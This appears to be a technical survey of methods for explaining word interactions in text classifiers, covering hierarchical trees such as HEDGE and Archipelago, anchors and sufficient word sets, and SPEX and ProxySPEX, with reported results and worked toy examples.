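These figures are weak evidence about the tree, because the words and their scores come from its bottom row. HEDGE would give a word the same score however it grouped the words in the rows above.

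In a second test, which does concern phrases, Chen, Zheng and Ji took the highest-scoring span of each review, scattered its words at random through the rest of the text and measured the drop in probability. For the LSTM, the drop on SST averaged 0.020 with HEDGE's spans and 0.015 with ACD's, and on IMDB it averaged 0.050 and 0.038. BERT's drops with HEDGE were much larger, at 0.124 on SST and 0.103 on IMDB, which suggests that BERT depends more on word order. However, scattering a long span disturbs the text more than scattering a short one, whether or not its words interact.

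Nine people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk then guessed the LSTM's predictions for 100 IMDB reviews. For each method they saw the feature with the highest score, which could be up to five words long. The guesses matched the LSTM's prediction in the following proportions:

| Method | Share of matching guesses |
|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.89 |
| LIME | 0.85 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.82 |
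| Sampled Shapley values | 0.78 |
| ACD | 0.68 |

The annotators also saw the review itself. The LSTM was right about 87% of IMDB reviews, so a person who understood the review could have ignored the explanation and still matched the model's predictions about as often as HEDGE's users did. The low score for ACD suggests that a poorly chosen phrase can mislead people, but the high score for HEDGE is weak evidence that its phrases helped them. HEDGE's users matched only 75% of BERT's predictions, although BERT was the most accurate of the three classifiers.

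The trees are more useful for comparing classifiers. BERT correctly labeled one SST review as positive, but the LSTM labeled it negative. HEDGE's tree for BERT contains the positive phrase "not a bad", while in the LSTM's tree "bad" stays negative and "not" has no effect on it.

### Words that are not neighbours

ACD extends a phrase by the next word, and HEDGE cuts a text into unbroken pieces, so every group in both kinds of tree is a span of consecutive words. In "not, in my view, a good film", the smallest span with both "not" and "good" is six words long, and its score also includes four words of little importance. In a long enough sentence, a negation and a distant adjective are grouped together only near the top of the tree, where it no longer shows which words changed the score.

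Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, call this restriction the connecting rule and give two arguments against it. First, transformers such as BERT compare all the words of a text in parallel, so their design doesn't limit them to neighbouring words. Second, some tasks require combining distant words. In one SST sentence, about a band whose courage in the face of repression "is inspiring", the important combination is "courage" with "is inspiring", but any span containing both would also include the six words between them, beginning with "in the face of". The need to combine distant words is greater when a classifier has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, because the words to compare are in different sentences.

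The first argument shows that BERT could combine distant words freely, but not that it does. The second argument is stronger. Both led to methods without the restriction.

### Islands of words

Archipelago, the method of Tsang and colleagues, tests every pair of words, however far apart, in both the full text and a masked version. Many pairs share the same classifier runs, so a text of p words needs p² + p + 2 runs, or 422 for 20 words and 10,102 for 100. It then keeps the few strongest pairs and merges any that share a word. In "not funny or clever", for example, the pairs "not, funny" and "not, clever" would become the group "not, funny, clever". Each remaining word forms its own group, and every group gets a phrase score.

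The result is a single layer of groups rather than a tree. Tsang and colleagues compare these groups to islands. One group they found in SST linked "lousy" to "un", a word fragment some distance away.

Merging pairs works because three or more words can have a joint interaction only if every pair among them interacts in some context. But interacting pairs do not guarantee a joint interaction. The merged group "not, funny, clever" may come from a joint effect of all three words or from two separate pairs, and merging does not show which. Archipelago can also miss a pair that interacts only when certain other words are present and others are missing. Tsang and colleagues assume such cases are rare. In support, they found that the list of strongest pairs changed little when they added a third, random context.

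On BERT, Archipelago's scores for SST phrases correlated more closely with human ratings than other methods' scores did. Among each method's highest and lowest 10% of scores, the correlation was 0.836 for Archipelago, 0.794 for SOC and 0.737 for integrated gradients. The Shapley interaction index had a correlation of −0.018 because it measures joint effects, not whether a phrase is positive. HEDGE avoids this problem by using the index only to choose where to split the text.

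The comparison favours Archipelago because Archipelago gives the classifier each phrase without the rest of its sentence, which is also how the SST raters saw each phrase. SST has ratings only for unbroken phrases, so the result does not extend to the scattered groups of words that distinguish Archipelago from the trees.

Users must also choose the number of groups. Tsang and colleagues used the three strongest pairs for text. *H-Sets* (2026), which uses Archipelago as a baseline for image classifiers, sets the number at five.

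### Trees without the adjacency rule

Ju and colleagues keep the tree and let any two groups join. Their method can use any existing way of scoring words. Two groups interact if removing one of them changes the score of the other:

interaction(a, b) = |A(a) − A(a, once b is gone)| + |A(b) − A(b, once a is gone)|

A(a) is the score of group a, and the vertical bars denote absolute value. In the first "not good" classifier, removing "good" changes the output by −1 when "not" is present and by 2 when it is absent, a difference of 3. Removing "not" also gives a difference of 3, so the total is 6, twice the size of the interaction calculated in the first section. At each step, the program joins the pair of groups with the largest total.

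Ju and colleagues based one version on removing words and another on LIME, and tested both on BERT. Besides SST, they used MNLI, in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows the drop in the probability of the predicted class, in percentage points. The last column averages eight tests, in which they deleted or masked 10% or 20% of each input's words on each dataset.

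| Method | SST, 20% deleted | MNLI, 20% deleted | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | 42.0 | 68.2 | 52.5 |
| LIME | 55.8 | 78.9 | 62.5 |
| ACD | 39.0 | 61.1 | 47.9 |
| HEDGE | 44.1 | 70.9 | 54.7 |
| Unrestricted tree, by removal | 56.3 | 76.8 | 63.6 |
| Unrestricted tree, with LIME | 61.9 | 87.3 | 68.5 |

The evaluation limited every method to the same number of words, so larger groups had no automatic advantage. The two unrestricted trees did 11 and 6 points better than the word scores they started from. But they differ from HEDGE and ACD both in which words they can join and in how they score words.

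To isolate the effect of the adjacency rule, Ju and colleagues reran the removal version but allowed it to join only neighbours. It still did better than word scores alone, but worse than the unrestricted version on both datasets at every number of masked words. Joining groups at random helped slightly on SST and hardly at all on MNLI, where the texts are longer and a random group is less likely to be meaningful. These results are the best evidence that the adjacency rule hides combinations that BERT uses.

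The size of the advantage is less certain. The deletion test suits methods that find words by deleting them, as Ju and colleagues acknowledge. The results also depend on how well researchers run the competing methods. On BERT and SST, Chen, Zheng and Ji found LIME far worse than HEDGE, whereas Ju and colleagues found LIME clearly better. An earlier version of the latter work, *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), gave LIME an average of 56.2, compared with 62.5 in the later version, but the same figures for the other existing methods.

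Dropping the rule also makes the explanation harder to read. Scattered groups do not fit into an ordinary tree diagram, so Ju and colleagues show only the newly joined group at each level. One such group, "available, has, a", comes from two sentences about a buffet. Ju and colleagues did not test the explanations on people because they thought a reliable study would need more participants than they could afford.

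### Faster trees and other structures

With n words, a program that may join any two groups has about n²/2 pairs to consider at the start. Chen and colleagues timed several methods on Yelp reviews with an average length of 256:

| Method | Seconds per review |
|---|---|
| HEDGE | 70.3 |
| Unrestricted tree, with LIME | 20.4 |
| Unrestricted tree, by removal | 16.2 |
| PE | 2.2 |

PE, their own method, avoids most of the search. It uses BERT's embeddings to estimate which words belong together, applying one trained transformation that reflects the classes and another that reflects grammar. It combines these estimates with the effect of removing words, then joins the groups with the best combined value first.

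PE gains this speed by giving up some faithfulness, because embeddings and grammar do not show how the classifier combined the words. In an example from Chen and colleagues, BERT classifies the question "What is the temperature at the center of the earth?" by the kind of answer it needs. PE grouped "center" with "temperature" and "earth" when the grammar term was on, but left "center" out of the group when the term was off. The classifier was the same both times, so at least one of the trees misrepresents it.

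Their deletion tests also reversed one of Ju and colleagues' results. On Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the average drop was 0.111 for HEDGE and 0.090 for the unrestricted tree built by removal. The ranking of these methods evidently depends on the data and the implementation, so a difference of a few hundredths is not a good reason to choose one over the other.

*Hierarchical Explanations for Text Classification Models* (Nie, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) presents another faster method. It first finds an important position in the text and then determines the direction of the interaction, so it doesn't have to examine every pair. Across six datasets and three classifiers, it was faster than the methods it was compared with, and its explanations were competitive in quality.

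*Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions* (Lu, Ma and Zhang, 2023) replaces the tree with a graph whose arrows show which word influences which. A tree gives each word one place and treats both sides of a join alike, although "not" changes the effect of "good" more than the reverse. In the graph, a word can have several arrows, so "not" can point to both "funny" and "clever".

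A grammatical parser can also supply the tree, so no search is needed. *SCAR* (2025) does this to divide a score for a whole text among its phrases, as feedback for training a language model. It uses Owen values, a form of Shapley value that averages only over orders in which the members of each group are added one after another. Four words in two pairs have 8 such orders instead of 24. The parser finds phrases that people recognise, but its tree doesn't depend on the classifier. A classifier that handles "not" correctly and one that ignores it would get the same tree with different scores.

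## Anchors: sets of words that fix a prediction

An anchor explains a prediction with a rule instead of a score. Under the rule, the classifier will almost always make the same prediction as long as a few specified words from the text are present. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) introduced the method in *Anchors*. In their main example, an LSTM labelled "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor was "not, bad". For a negative review, the anchor was "not, good".

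Anchors address a weakness of word scores. LIME gave "not" a positive weight in the first review, so a reader might expect "not" to count as positive in other reviews. An anchor applies only to texts that contain all of its words, so one that combines "not" with other words implies nothing about "not" alone. Anchors also don't score individual words, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of scoring methods, treats them as a borderline case.

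### Precision and coverage

To test a rule, a program keeps the rule's words in place and randomly replaces some of the others. Precision is the share of these perturbed texts that keep the original label. Coverage is the share of texts that the rule applies to. To estimate coverage, the program generates texts in which any word may change and counts how many still contain all of the rule's words. Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95 and prefer the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach it.

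The precision figures in the table below are invented. The program keeps each word outside the rule with a probability of ½ and otherwise replaces it with a random word of the same kind. A two-word rule therefore has a coverage of ½ × ½ = ¼.

| Words in the rule | Precision, "This movie is not bad" | Precision, "This movie is not good" | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.52 | 1 |
| not | 0.65 | 0.83 | 1/2 |
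| bad (or good) | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1/2 |
| not, bad (or good) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1/4 |
| movie, not, bad (or good) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1/8 |
| all five words | 1 | 1 | 1/32 |

No single word passes the threshold, but the pair does in both texts. Adding "movie" hardly changes the precision and halves the coverage.

Adding a word to a rule cannot raise its coverage, because every text that contains the longer rule's words also contains the shorter rule's. It usually raises precision but can lower it. For example, if a classifier rates "a bad start but a brilliant film" as positive, keeping "bad" in place makes the positive label less likely. A rule that contains every word of a text always has a precision of 1, but it describes only that text.

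Long anchors are most common where the classifier is unsure. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which the classifier predicted a person's income with a probability of only 0.57, and the anchor listed nine of the person's twelve attributes. They suggest that LIME may be more useful in such cases, since the long rule shows little except that the classifier was unsure.

### Adding one word at a time

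A text of 20 words has over a million possible rules, so the program builds them up gradually:

1. It starts with an empty rule and makes one candidate for each word in the text.
2. It estimates the candidates' precision by running the classifier on perturbed texts.
3. It keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them reaches 0.95.
4. It extends each of the ten by one more word and repeats the process. It drops any candidate whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor found so far, and stops when none remain.

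The second step takes most of the computation. An algorithm called KL-LUCB keeps a lower and an upper bound on each candidate's true precision. It repeatedly samples one text for the candidate with the best estimate and one for the other candidate with the highest upper bound, so it draws few samples for weak candidates. To decide whether a rule passes, the program continues sampling until the rule's lower bound is above 0.95 or its upper bound is below 0.95.

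The number of samples needed depends on how close the rule's precision is to the threshold. If the first 20 perturbed texts all keep the label, the true precision could still be 0.85, since a rule with that precision has a 4% chance of doing this. Even with no failures, it takes 59 texts to be 95% confident that the precision is at least 0.95. For the rule "not, bad", which has a precision of 0.97, it takes roughly 600 texts with a standard confidence bound.

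The search may not find the shortest possible rule. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* that finding the smallest sufficient set for a neural network is NP-complete even if every missing feature has one fixed replacement, and harder still if the replacements are random. No known algorithm solves every case of such problems quickly.

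In 2018 an explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes. The method is slower when the classifier is a large language model. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to classify sentences from film reviews, and each anchor took an average of 513 seconds. To save time, they store unfinished rules with a precision of about 0.8. For a new text, their program retrieves a rule from a similar text, replaces its words with the closest ones in the new text, and adds words until the precision reaches 0.95. This took 59 seconds per text, but the average anchor grew from 4.3 to 5.4 words and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09.

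### What anchors select in simple classifiers

The best way to check anchors is to test them on a classifier whose workings are already known. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) did this for classifiers that use weighted word counts. To make proofs possible, they studied a version of the method that examines every possible rule and picks the shortest one that passes. Each word outside the rule has a probability of ½ of being replaced by the token "UNK", as in the method's standard software.

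One of their classifiers labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor is "very, good", as it should be. But suppose "very" occurs several times. The classifier needs only one of them, and the chance that at least one survives is 1 − (½)^m for m occurrences:

| Occurrences of "very" | Precision of the rule "good" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.94 |
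| 5 | 0.97 |

When "good" occurs five times, it passes the threshold alone, and the anchor no longer includes "very". Lopardo and colleagues saw the same change when they ran the standard software 100 times. The shorter rule is misleading because the classifier depends on "very" as much as before.

For linear classifiers, the method approximately adds words in descending order of their weight multiplied by their rarity in the training texts, and stops when the precision is high enough. It never adds words that count against the prediction, which is reassuring, but the resulting anchor is only the top of a list of word scores.

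In practice the match was looser. Lopardo and colleagues compared anchors from the standard software with the words their analysis predicted, measuring overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both sets. For logistic regression, the overlap averaged 0.69 on short restaurant reviews and 0.32 on IMDB reviews. It rose to 0.82 and 0.59 when they included only predictions with a probability below 0.75. If the classifier is very confident, many different rules pass, and the software picks one more or less at random. A reader who sees only that rule can't tell that others would have worked equally well.

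The standard software can include irrelevant words in an anchor. In one test, "indie" appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors although its weight was zero. The exhaustive version provably leaves out any word that the classifier ignores.

### The choice of replacement words

Ribeiro and colleagues describe replacing words with similar words of the same grammatical type, whereas the standard software replaces them with "UNK". Both choices affect a rule's precision. "UNK" produces unnatural texts, on which the classifier may behave oddly. Similar words keep the text readable, but they can hide the importance of the words they replace. If the program replaces "great" with "amazing", the review stays positive, so a rule without "great" appears precise.

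*Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) addresses this by replacing words with others that are the same part of speech but have the opposite sentiment. Its method, FRED, also searches for the smallest set of words whose removal substantially lowers the prediction.

The standard software can also use BERT to generate replacement words. On 50 restaurant reviews, Lopardo and colleagues found that the resulting anchors matched the predictions of their analysis about as well as anchors made with "UNK", but were longer and took ten times as long to find.

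The replacement also determines what "sufficient" means. Bassan and colleagues distinguish sets that preserve the prediction with one fixed replacement, with most random replacements, or with every replacement in an allowed range. Anchors are sufficient in the second sense, so a precision of 0.95 allows one exception in 20 replacements. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) uses the third sense and can find the fewest words to add to an anchor to remove its exceptions.

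### Tests with students

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Two tasks used tables of personal data to predict income and reoffending, and two used a system that answers questions about an image, where the anchor consisted of words from the question. None of the tasks was text classification. Students predicted what the model would do on new cases and could answer "I don't know". The table shows the results before and after they saw one explanation.

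| | Income | Reoffending | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation: cases answered | 79.6% | 63.5% | 39.8% | 30.8% |
| No explanation: answers correct | 54.8% | 83.1% | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| LIME: cases answered | 89.2% | 55.4% | 71.5% | 54.2% |
| LIME: answers correct | 68.3% | 98.1% | 57.5% | 76.3% |
| Anchor: cases answered | 43.1% | 24.6% | 31.9% | 27.3% |
| Anchor: answers correct | 100% | 97.8% | 93.0% | 98.9% |

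Anchors mainly helped students know when not to guess. When students did answer, they were nearly always right, and they were faster. On the income task, they took 13 seconds per prediction with anchors and 28.5 with LIME. But they answered far fewer questions with anchors. Multiplying the percentage of cases answered by the percentage of those answers that were right, they correctly predicted about 43% of all income cases with anchors and 61% with LIME.

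Hase and Bansal (2020) removed that benefit in *Evaluating Explainable AI* by making students answer every question. The film-review sentences they used included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions, so that judging the review itself would not help. Anchors raised the students' accuracy by 1.7 percentage points from about 63% on average, with a margin of error of 9.4 points. The study found no clear sign of a useful effect, but it was too small to rule one out.

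One of their examples shows why an anchor may not help with a changed text. The classifier rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". Students then had to predict the label after the opening was changed to "A teary film" and two other words were changed. The label became negative, but students couldn't infer this from the anchor because it covers only texts with "bittersweet". The anchor shows that the word is enough for a positive prediction but doesn't show whether the word is necessary.

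### Sufficient and necessary n-grams

Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020) look for both kinds of evidence in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*. They study convolutional classifiers, in which each filter passes on one n-gram from the text. Their program finds the n-grams that favour the predicted class and switches off the filters behind them, starting with the least important:

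- A set of n-grams is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the program switches off all the other favourable n-grams.
- An n-gram is necessary if switching it off changes the prediction.

In "soggy and not good", the bigram "not good" was both sufficient and necessary for the negative label. In the question "How tall is the building?", "how tall" was sufficient for predicting that the answer is a number, but no n-gram was necessary. An anchor would not have shown that other parts of the question could evidently support the same prediction.

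The method also exposed an error in which the classifier labelled "Not bad and very comprehensible" as negative because of "not" alone. It made the same mistake with "Not frightening in the least and very realistic", but switched to positive when Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze removed "not". The classifier was trained on only 2,250 sentences and had not learned that "not" can reverse criticism.

"Sufficient" has a narrower meaning here than in *Anchors*. The program leaves all the evidence against the prediction in place and tests only one text, so it doesn't give precision or coverage for other texts. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze support the method mainly with selected examples, which don't show how often it finds useful sets.

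### Word order and interactions

An anchor lists words without showing their order or how far apart they are. In *ReX*, Liu and Zhang (2022) describe an LSTM that rated "He never fails in any exam" positive and "He never attends any lecture, so he fails in any exam" negative. Both predictions had the same anchor, "never, fails". The two resulting rules contradict each other, although each may be precise for texts similar to its own sentence.

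Ribeiro and colleagues considered such conflicts unlikely. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their experiments on tables of personal data and found conflicting anchors for every dataset and type of model.

Liu and Zhang address this by adding positions to the rule, such as "fails" coming directly after "never". For an LSTM trained on SST, this raised average coverage from 5.1% to 12.3% and precision from 93.5% to 95.8%. In a test with 19 students, the share of correct answers rose from 48.3% to 87.3%. The test sentences had words deleted or swapped, which favours rules with positions. But the score for ordinary anchors was also low partly because students misunderstood them. Strictly, an anchor covers only texts of the same length with its words in the same places, and students often applied it to other texts.

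A rule also does not show whether its words interact. Suppose a linear classifier adds 1 for "great", adds 1 for "tasty" and subtracts 1.5 for "slow", and labels a text positive if the total is above zero. For "great, tasty, slow", with each word outside the rule kept half of the time, "great" and "tasty" each have a precision of 0.75. Together they have a precision of 1, so they form an anchor that looks just like "not, bad". The interaction formula separates the two cases, using precision as the value function:

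- great, tasty: 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.50 = 0
- not, bad: 0.97 − 0.65 − 0.52 + 0.50 = 0.30

The cut-off between classes can itself create interactions on this scale, so the figure needs some caution. If each of two words is sufficient on its own, the anchor normally contains only one of them, because the shorter rule has higher coverage. The search already estimates the precision of single words, so reporting these estimates with the anchor would require little extra computation.

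## SPEX and ProxySPEX: finding word combinations in long texts

Finding all the interactions behind a prediction takes far more work than finding an anchor, where the search can stop as soon as one short rule passes. A text of 100 words contains 3.9 million groups of four words and 75 million groups of five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) and *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) look for the strongest interactions without testing every candidate. Both can handle reviews of several hundred words, but they need thousands of classifier runs per review and assume that only a few combinations matter.

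### The cost of listing every combination

Older methods score every group of words up to a chosen order d, and the number of groups grows roughly as nᵈ for a text of n words. Faith-Shap, by Tsai and colleagues, predicts the classifier's output v(S) as a constant plus the scores of all groups of up to d words in S. A weighted regression finds the scores that minimize the squared errors over all subsets S, while keeping the predictions exact for the empty text and the full text. With d = 1, the scores are the Shapley values.

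The Shapley-Taylor scores of Dhamdhere and colleagues also add up to the full change in output, but they divide large interactions differently. A group of fewer than d words receives only its own interaction, while groups of exactly d words also share the interactions among more than d words.

Suppose a classifier gives "second to none" a score of 1 and every incomplete version a score of 0 (invented figures). With d = 2, neither method can give a score to the three words together, so both have to express the effect through words and pairs:

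| | Classifier | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of each word | – | 0 | −0.17 |
| Score of each pair | – | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Output with one word unmasked | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Output with two words unmasked | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Output with all three unmasked | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Faith-Shap's total squared error is 0.17, compared with 0.33, but it gives each word a negative score even though no word has any effect alone. Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley-Taylor gives the largest groups too much credit. They also reject the Shapley interaction index, which HEDGE uses, because its scores don't add up to the output.

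Exact scores of either kind require running the classifier on every subset of the text's words. Sampling reduces the number of runs but not the number of scores. With d = 3, there are 1,350 scores for 20 words and 166,750 for 100 words. Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of such methods at about 20 words. In their tests on film reviews, they could compute fourth-order scores for up to 15 words, third-order for up to 31, and second-order for up to 63.

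### Few combinations, and mostly small ones

The main example in *SPEX* is "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes the sentence's score from positive to negative. Methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, which hides that the words are positive only in combination.

A long review may contain a few dozen such combinations, but the words in most groups don't interact. Kang and colleagues therefore assume that the value function is sparse, meaning nearly all interactions are close to zero. They also assume that it is low-degree, meaning the large interactions involve few words, usually fewer than five.

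If this is true, a program can measure many candidates at once. A laboratory that expects few infected blood samples can similarly save tests by mixing samples and investigating only the mixtures that test positive. SPEX mixes word combinations, and it needs a form of the value function in which the mixtures are easy to separate.

### The value function in Fourier form

The Fourier transform, best known for splitting a sound into pure tones, also works on a function of masked and unmasked words. It gives every group of words T a coefficient F(T). To calculate the output for a set of unmasked words S, we add F(T) if S contains an even number of the words in T and subtract it if S contains an odd number:

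v(S) = sum over all T of (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T)

Here |S ∩ T| is the number of words that S and T share. The coefficients come from the same signs in reverse:

F(T) = average over all S of (−1)^|S ∩ T| × v(S)

For the first "not good" classifier, whose outputs are 0 for the empty text, −0.5 for "not", 2 for "good" and −1.5 for both words, this gives:

| Group T | Calculation | F(T) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0 − 0.5 + 2 − 1.5) / 4 | 0 |
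| not | (0 + 0.5 + 2 + 1.5) / 4 | 1 |
| good | (0 − 0.5 − 2 + 1.5) / 4 | −0.25 |
| not, good | (0 + 0.5 − 2 − 1.5) / 4 | −0.75 |

The output for "good" alone is then 0 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.75 = 2, as it should be.

The coefficients are awkward to read because "not" lowers the score but has a positive coefficient. Multiplying a word's coefficient by −2 gives its Banzhaf value, which is its average effect on the score when all subsets of the other words count equally. The Banzhaf values are −2 for "not" and +0.5 for "good", the same as the Shapley values because there are only two words. Multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives the interaction, −3. The second "not good" classifier, which ignores negation, has the same coefficients for the single words but 0 for the pair.

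Kang and colleagues prefer Fourier coefficients to interactions because the coefficients are less sensitive to noise. Converting a coefficient into an interaction doubles any error once for each word in the group, so an error of 0.01 in a five-word coefficient becomes 0.32. An earlier algorithm that searched for interactions directly failed in practice for this reason.

The disadvantage is that one joint effect spreads over many coefficients. "Second to none" has one interaction, among all three words, but its Fourier form has eight coefficients of +0.125 or −0.125, one for each subset of those words.

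### Masks that add coefficients together

SPEX does not mask words independently. It connects each word to a random selection of switches, and a word stays in the text if an odd number of its switches are on. Take "never fails to impress" with two switches, A and B:

- never: A
- fails: B
- to: A and B
- impress: A

The switches have four settings, which produce four masked texts: an empty one, "never to impress", "fails to" and "never fails impress". A Fourier transform of the four outputs can't recover all 16 coefficients of the sentence. It produces four sums, each containing four coefficients. One of them is

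F(to) + F(never, fails) + F(fails, impress) + F(never, to, impress).

If "never fails" is the only important combination among these four, the sum is almost equal to its coefficient. The program must still identify which words that coefficient belongs to.

Two important combinations may also fall into the same sum. Kang and colleagues reduce this risk by using eight switches, which give 256 sums, and by running the procedure three times with different random connections. If a review has 100 important combinations, each has a 68% chance of being alone in its sum in any one run and a 97% chance of being alone in at least one of the three.

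### Shifts that identify the words

To identify a combination, the program runs the same masks again with certain words flipped, so that they are present where they were masked and masked where they were present. Kang and colleagues call this a shift. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the flipped words:

| Flipped word | to | never, fails | fails, impress | never, to, impress |
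|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | same | changes | same | changes |
| fails | same | changes | changes | same |
| to | changes | same | same | changes |
| impress | same | same | changes | changes |

If the sum changes sign when "never" or "fails" is flipped, and at no other time, it must belong to "never fails".

Flipping one word at a time would take 100 shifts for a text of 100 words, but flipping groups of words takes fewer. If the important combination is a single word, seven shifts are enough. The program numbers the words in binary, and each shift flips all the words whose numbers have a 1 in a particular position. The pattern of sign changes then gives the important word's number.

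Pairs and larger groups need more shifts, because different groups could produce the same pattern. SPEX chooses the shifts with a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. Such a code adds check digits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors. In SPEX, the message is the word combination, the check digits are the sign changes, and the errors come from the small coefficients in the same sum.

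In the basic decoder, the number of words in the combination plus the number of wrong signs must not exceed a setting, t. Kang and colleagues set t to 5, so this decoder can identify "never fails" even if three signs are wrong, but a five-word combination only if every sign is right. A refined decoder does somewhat better by treating signs as doubtful when the measured value is close to zero.

After the program identifies a combination, it subtracts its coefficient from the sums in all three repetitions. A sum that contained two important combinations may now contain only one, which the program can then decode. It continues until it finds no new combinations. The coefficients it has found form a surrogate, a simpler function that predicts the classifier's output for any mask.

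The number of classifier runs is approximately

C × 2ᵇ × t × log₂ n,

where C is the number of repetitions and b the number of switches. With C = 3, b = 8, t = 5 and n = 100, this is 3 × 256 × 5 × 6.64, or about 25,500. The experiments actually used 31,488 runs for texts of this length, because BCH codes come only in certain sizes and the unshifted masks also count. The number grows slowly with the length of the text and reaches 43,008 for texts of 974 to 1,992 words.

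### Decision trees instead of codes

Tens of thousands of runs are practical for a small classifier but take a lot of compute for a large language model. ProxySPEX needs fewer runs because it assumes that when a combination of words has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. For example, if the coefficient of "never fails impress" is large, those of "never fails" and "fails impress" probably are as well.

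Butler and colleagues tested this on 20 film reviews. They listed the word groups with the largest coefficients in each review, removed one word at a time from each group, and checked whether the remaining group was also on the list. On average, more than 80% of the remaining groups were. This measure is lenient because removing the only word from a one-word group leaves the empty group, which is normally on the list. For example, if the list contains the empty group, "never", "plot" and "never fails", only "never fails" lacks a subset ("fails"), and the rate is 87.5%. On a stricter measure, which requires every subset to be on the list, the rate fell as the list grew but remained high.

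Part of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier form. "Second to none" has equally large coefficients for all its subsets, although none of its parts has any effect alone. The hierarchy is therefore useful for finding combinations, but it isn't evidence that the smaller ones affect the classifier's output on their own.

The search uses gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree asks a series of questions about which words are present and ends in a number. Boosting adds many such trees together, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. A tree may first split on "never" and then, among the texts that contain it, on "fails", so combinations build up one word at a time. ProxySPEX works as follows:

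1. The program masks words at random and records the classifier's outputs.
2. It fits boosted trees that predict the output from the list of unmasked words.
3. It calculates the Fourier coefficients of the trees, which requires no further classifier runs.
4. It keeps the largest coefficients and can refit their values to the recorded outputs.

In the third step, the program works from the ends of each tree towards its root. At each question, it averages the coefficients from the "absent" and "present" branches. Half the difference between them becomes the coefficient of the group with the new word added.

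A tree for the first "not good" classifier could split on "not" and then on "good". If "not" is absent, the output is 0 without "good" and 2 with it, so the average is 1 and the coefficient for "good" is −1. If "not" is present, the outputs are −0.5 and −1.5, so the average is −1 and the coefficient is 0.5. Combining the branches gives the coefficients in the earlier table: (1 − 1) / 2 = 0 for the empty group, (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 for "not", (−1 + 0.5) / 2 = −0.25 for "good" and (−1 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.75 for the pair.

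Trees can miss a combination whose words have no average effect of their own. Suppose the output is 1 if exactly one of two words is present and 0 otherwise. Splitting on either word alone doesn't improve the predictions, so the training algorithm may never make the first split. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness by showing that boosted trees performed poorly on artificial functions made of five-word groups without their subsets.

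### Results on film reviews

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 reviews, 152 from IMDB and 8 from SST. They divided the reviews into eight groups of 20, with reviews of similar length in each group. The classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They replaced masked words with a token for unknown words and used the score of the positive class as v.

They measured faithfulness by how well each surrogate predicted the classifier's outputs for 10,000 new random masks of the same review:

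R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average output)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means worse than that. In the table, LIME represents methods that score single words. Faith-Banzhaf is a variant of Faith-Shap that gives all masks equal weight. For the three methods on the right, the table shows the best result among the orders the researchers could compute.

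| Words in review | SPEX | LIME | Faith-Banzhaf | Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.82 | −0.30 |
| 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | – | – | – |
| 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | – | – | – |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | – | – | – |
| 512–1,023 | 0.73 | 0.61 | – | – | – |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – | – | – |

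On short reviews, listing every combination worked about as well as SPEX. The perfect score in the first row is unsurprising, because SPEX uses at least as many model runs as a text of up to 14 words has subsets. SPEX's advantage is that it still works on longer reviews, where its R² was 0.12 to 0.21 higher than LIME's. The results for the longest reviews call for some caution, because the standard DistilBERT reads at most 512 tokens and may not have processed the later parts of these reviews.

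Butler and colleagues used the same classifier on 20 IMDB reviews of 256 to 512 words. They compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with LASSO, a linear regression that selects a limited number of single words. They used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n runs, or about 6,900 to 27,700 for a 400-word review. ProxySPEX kept improving with more runs after LASSO had stopped. About 200 of the coefficients from the trees matched the accuracy of the full set.

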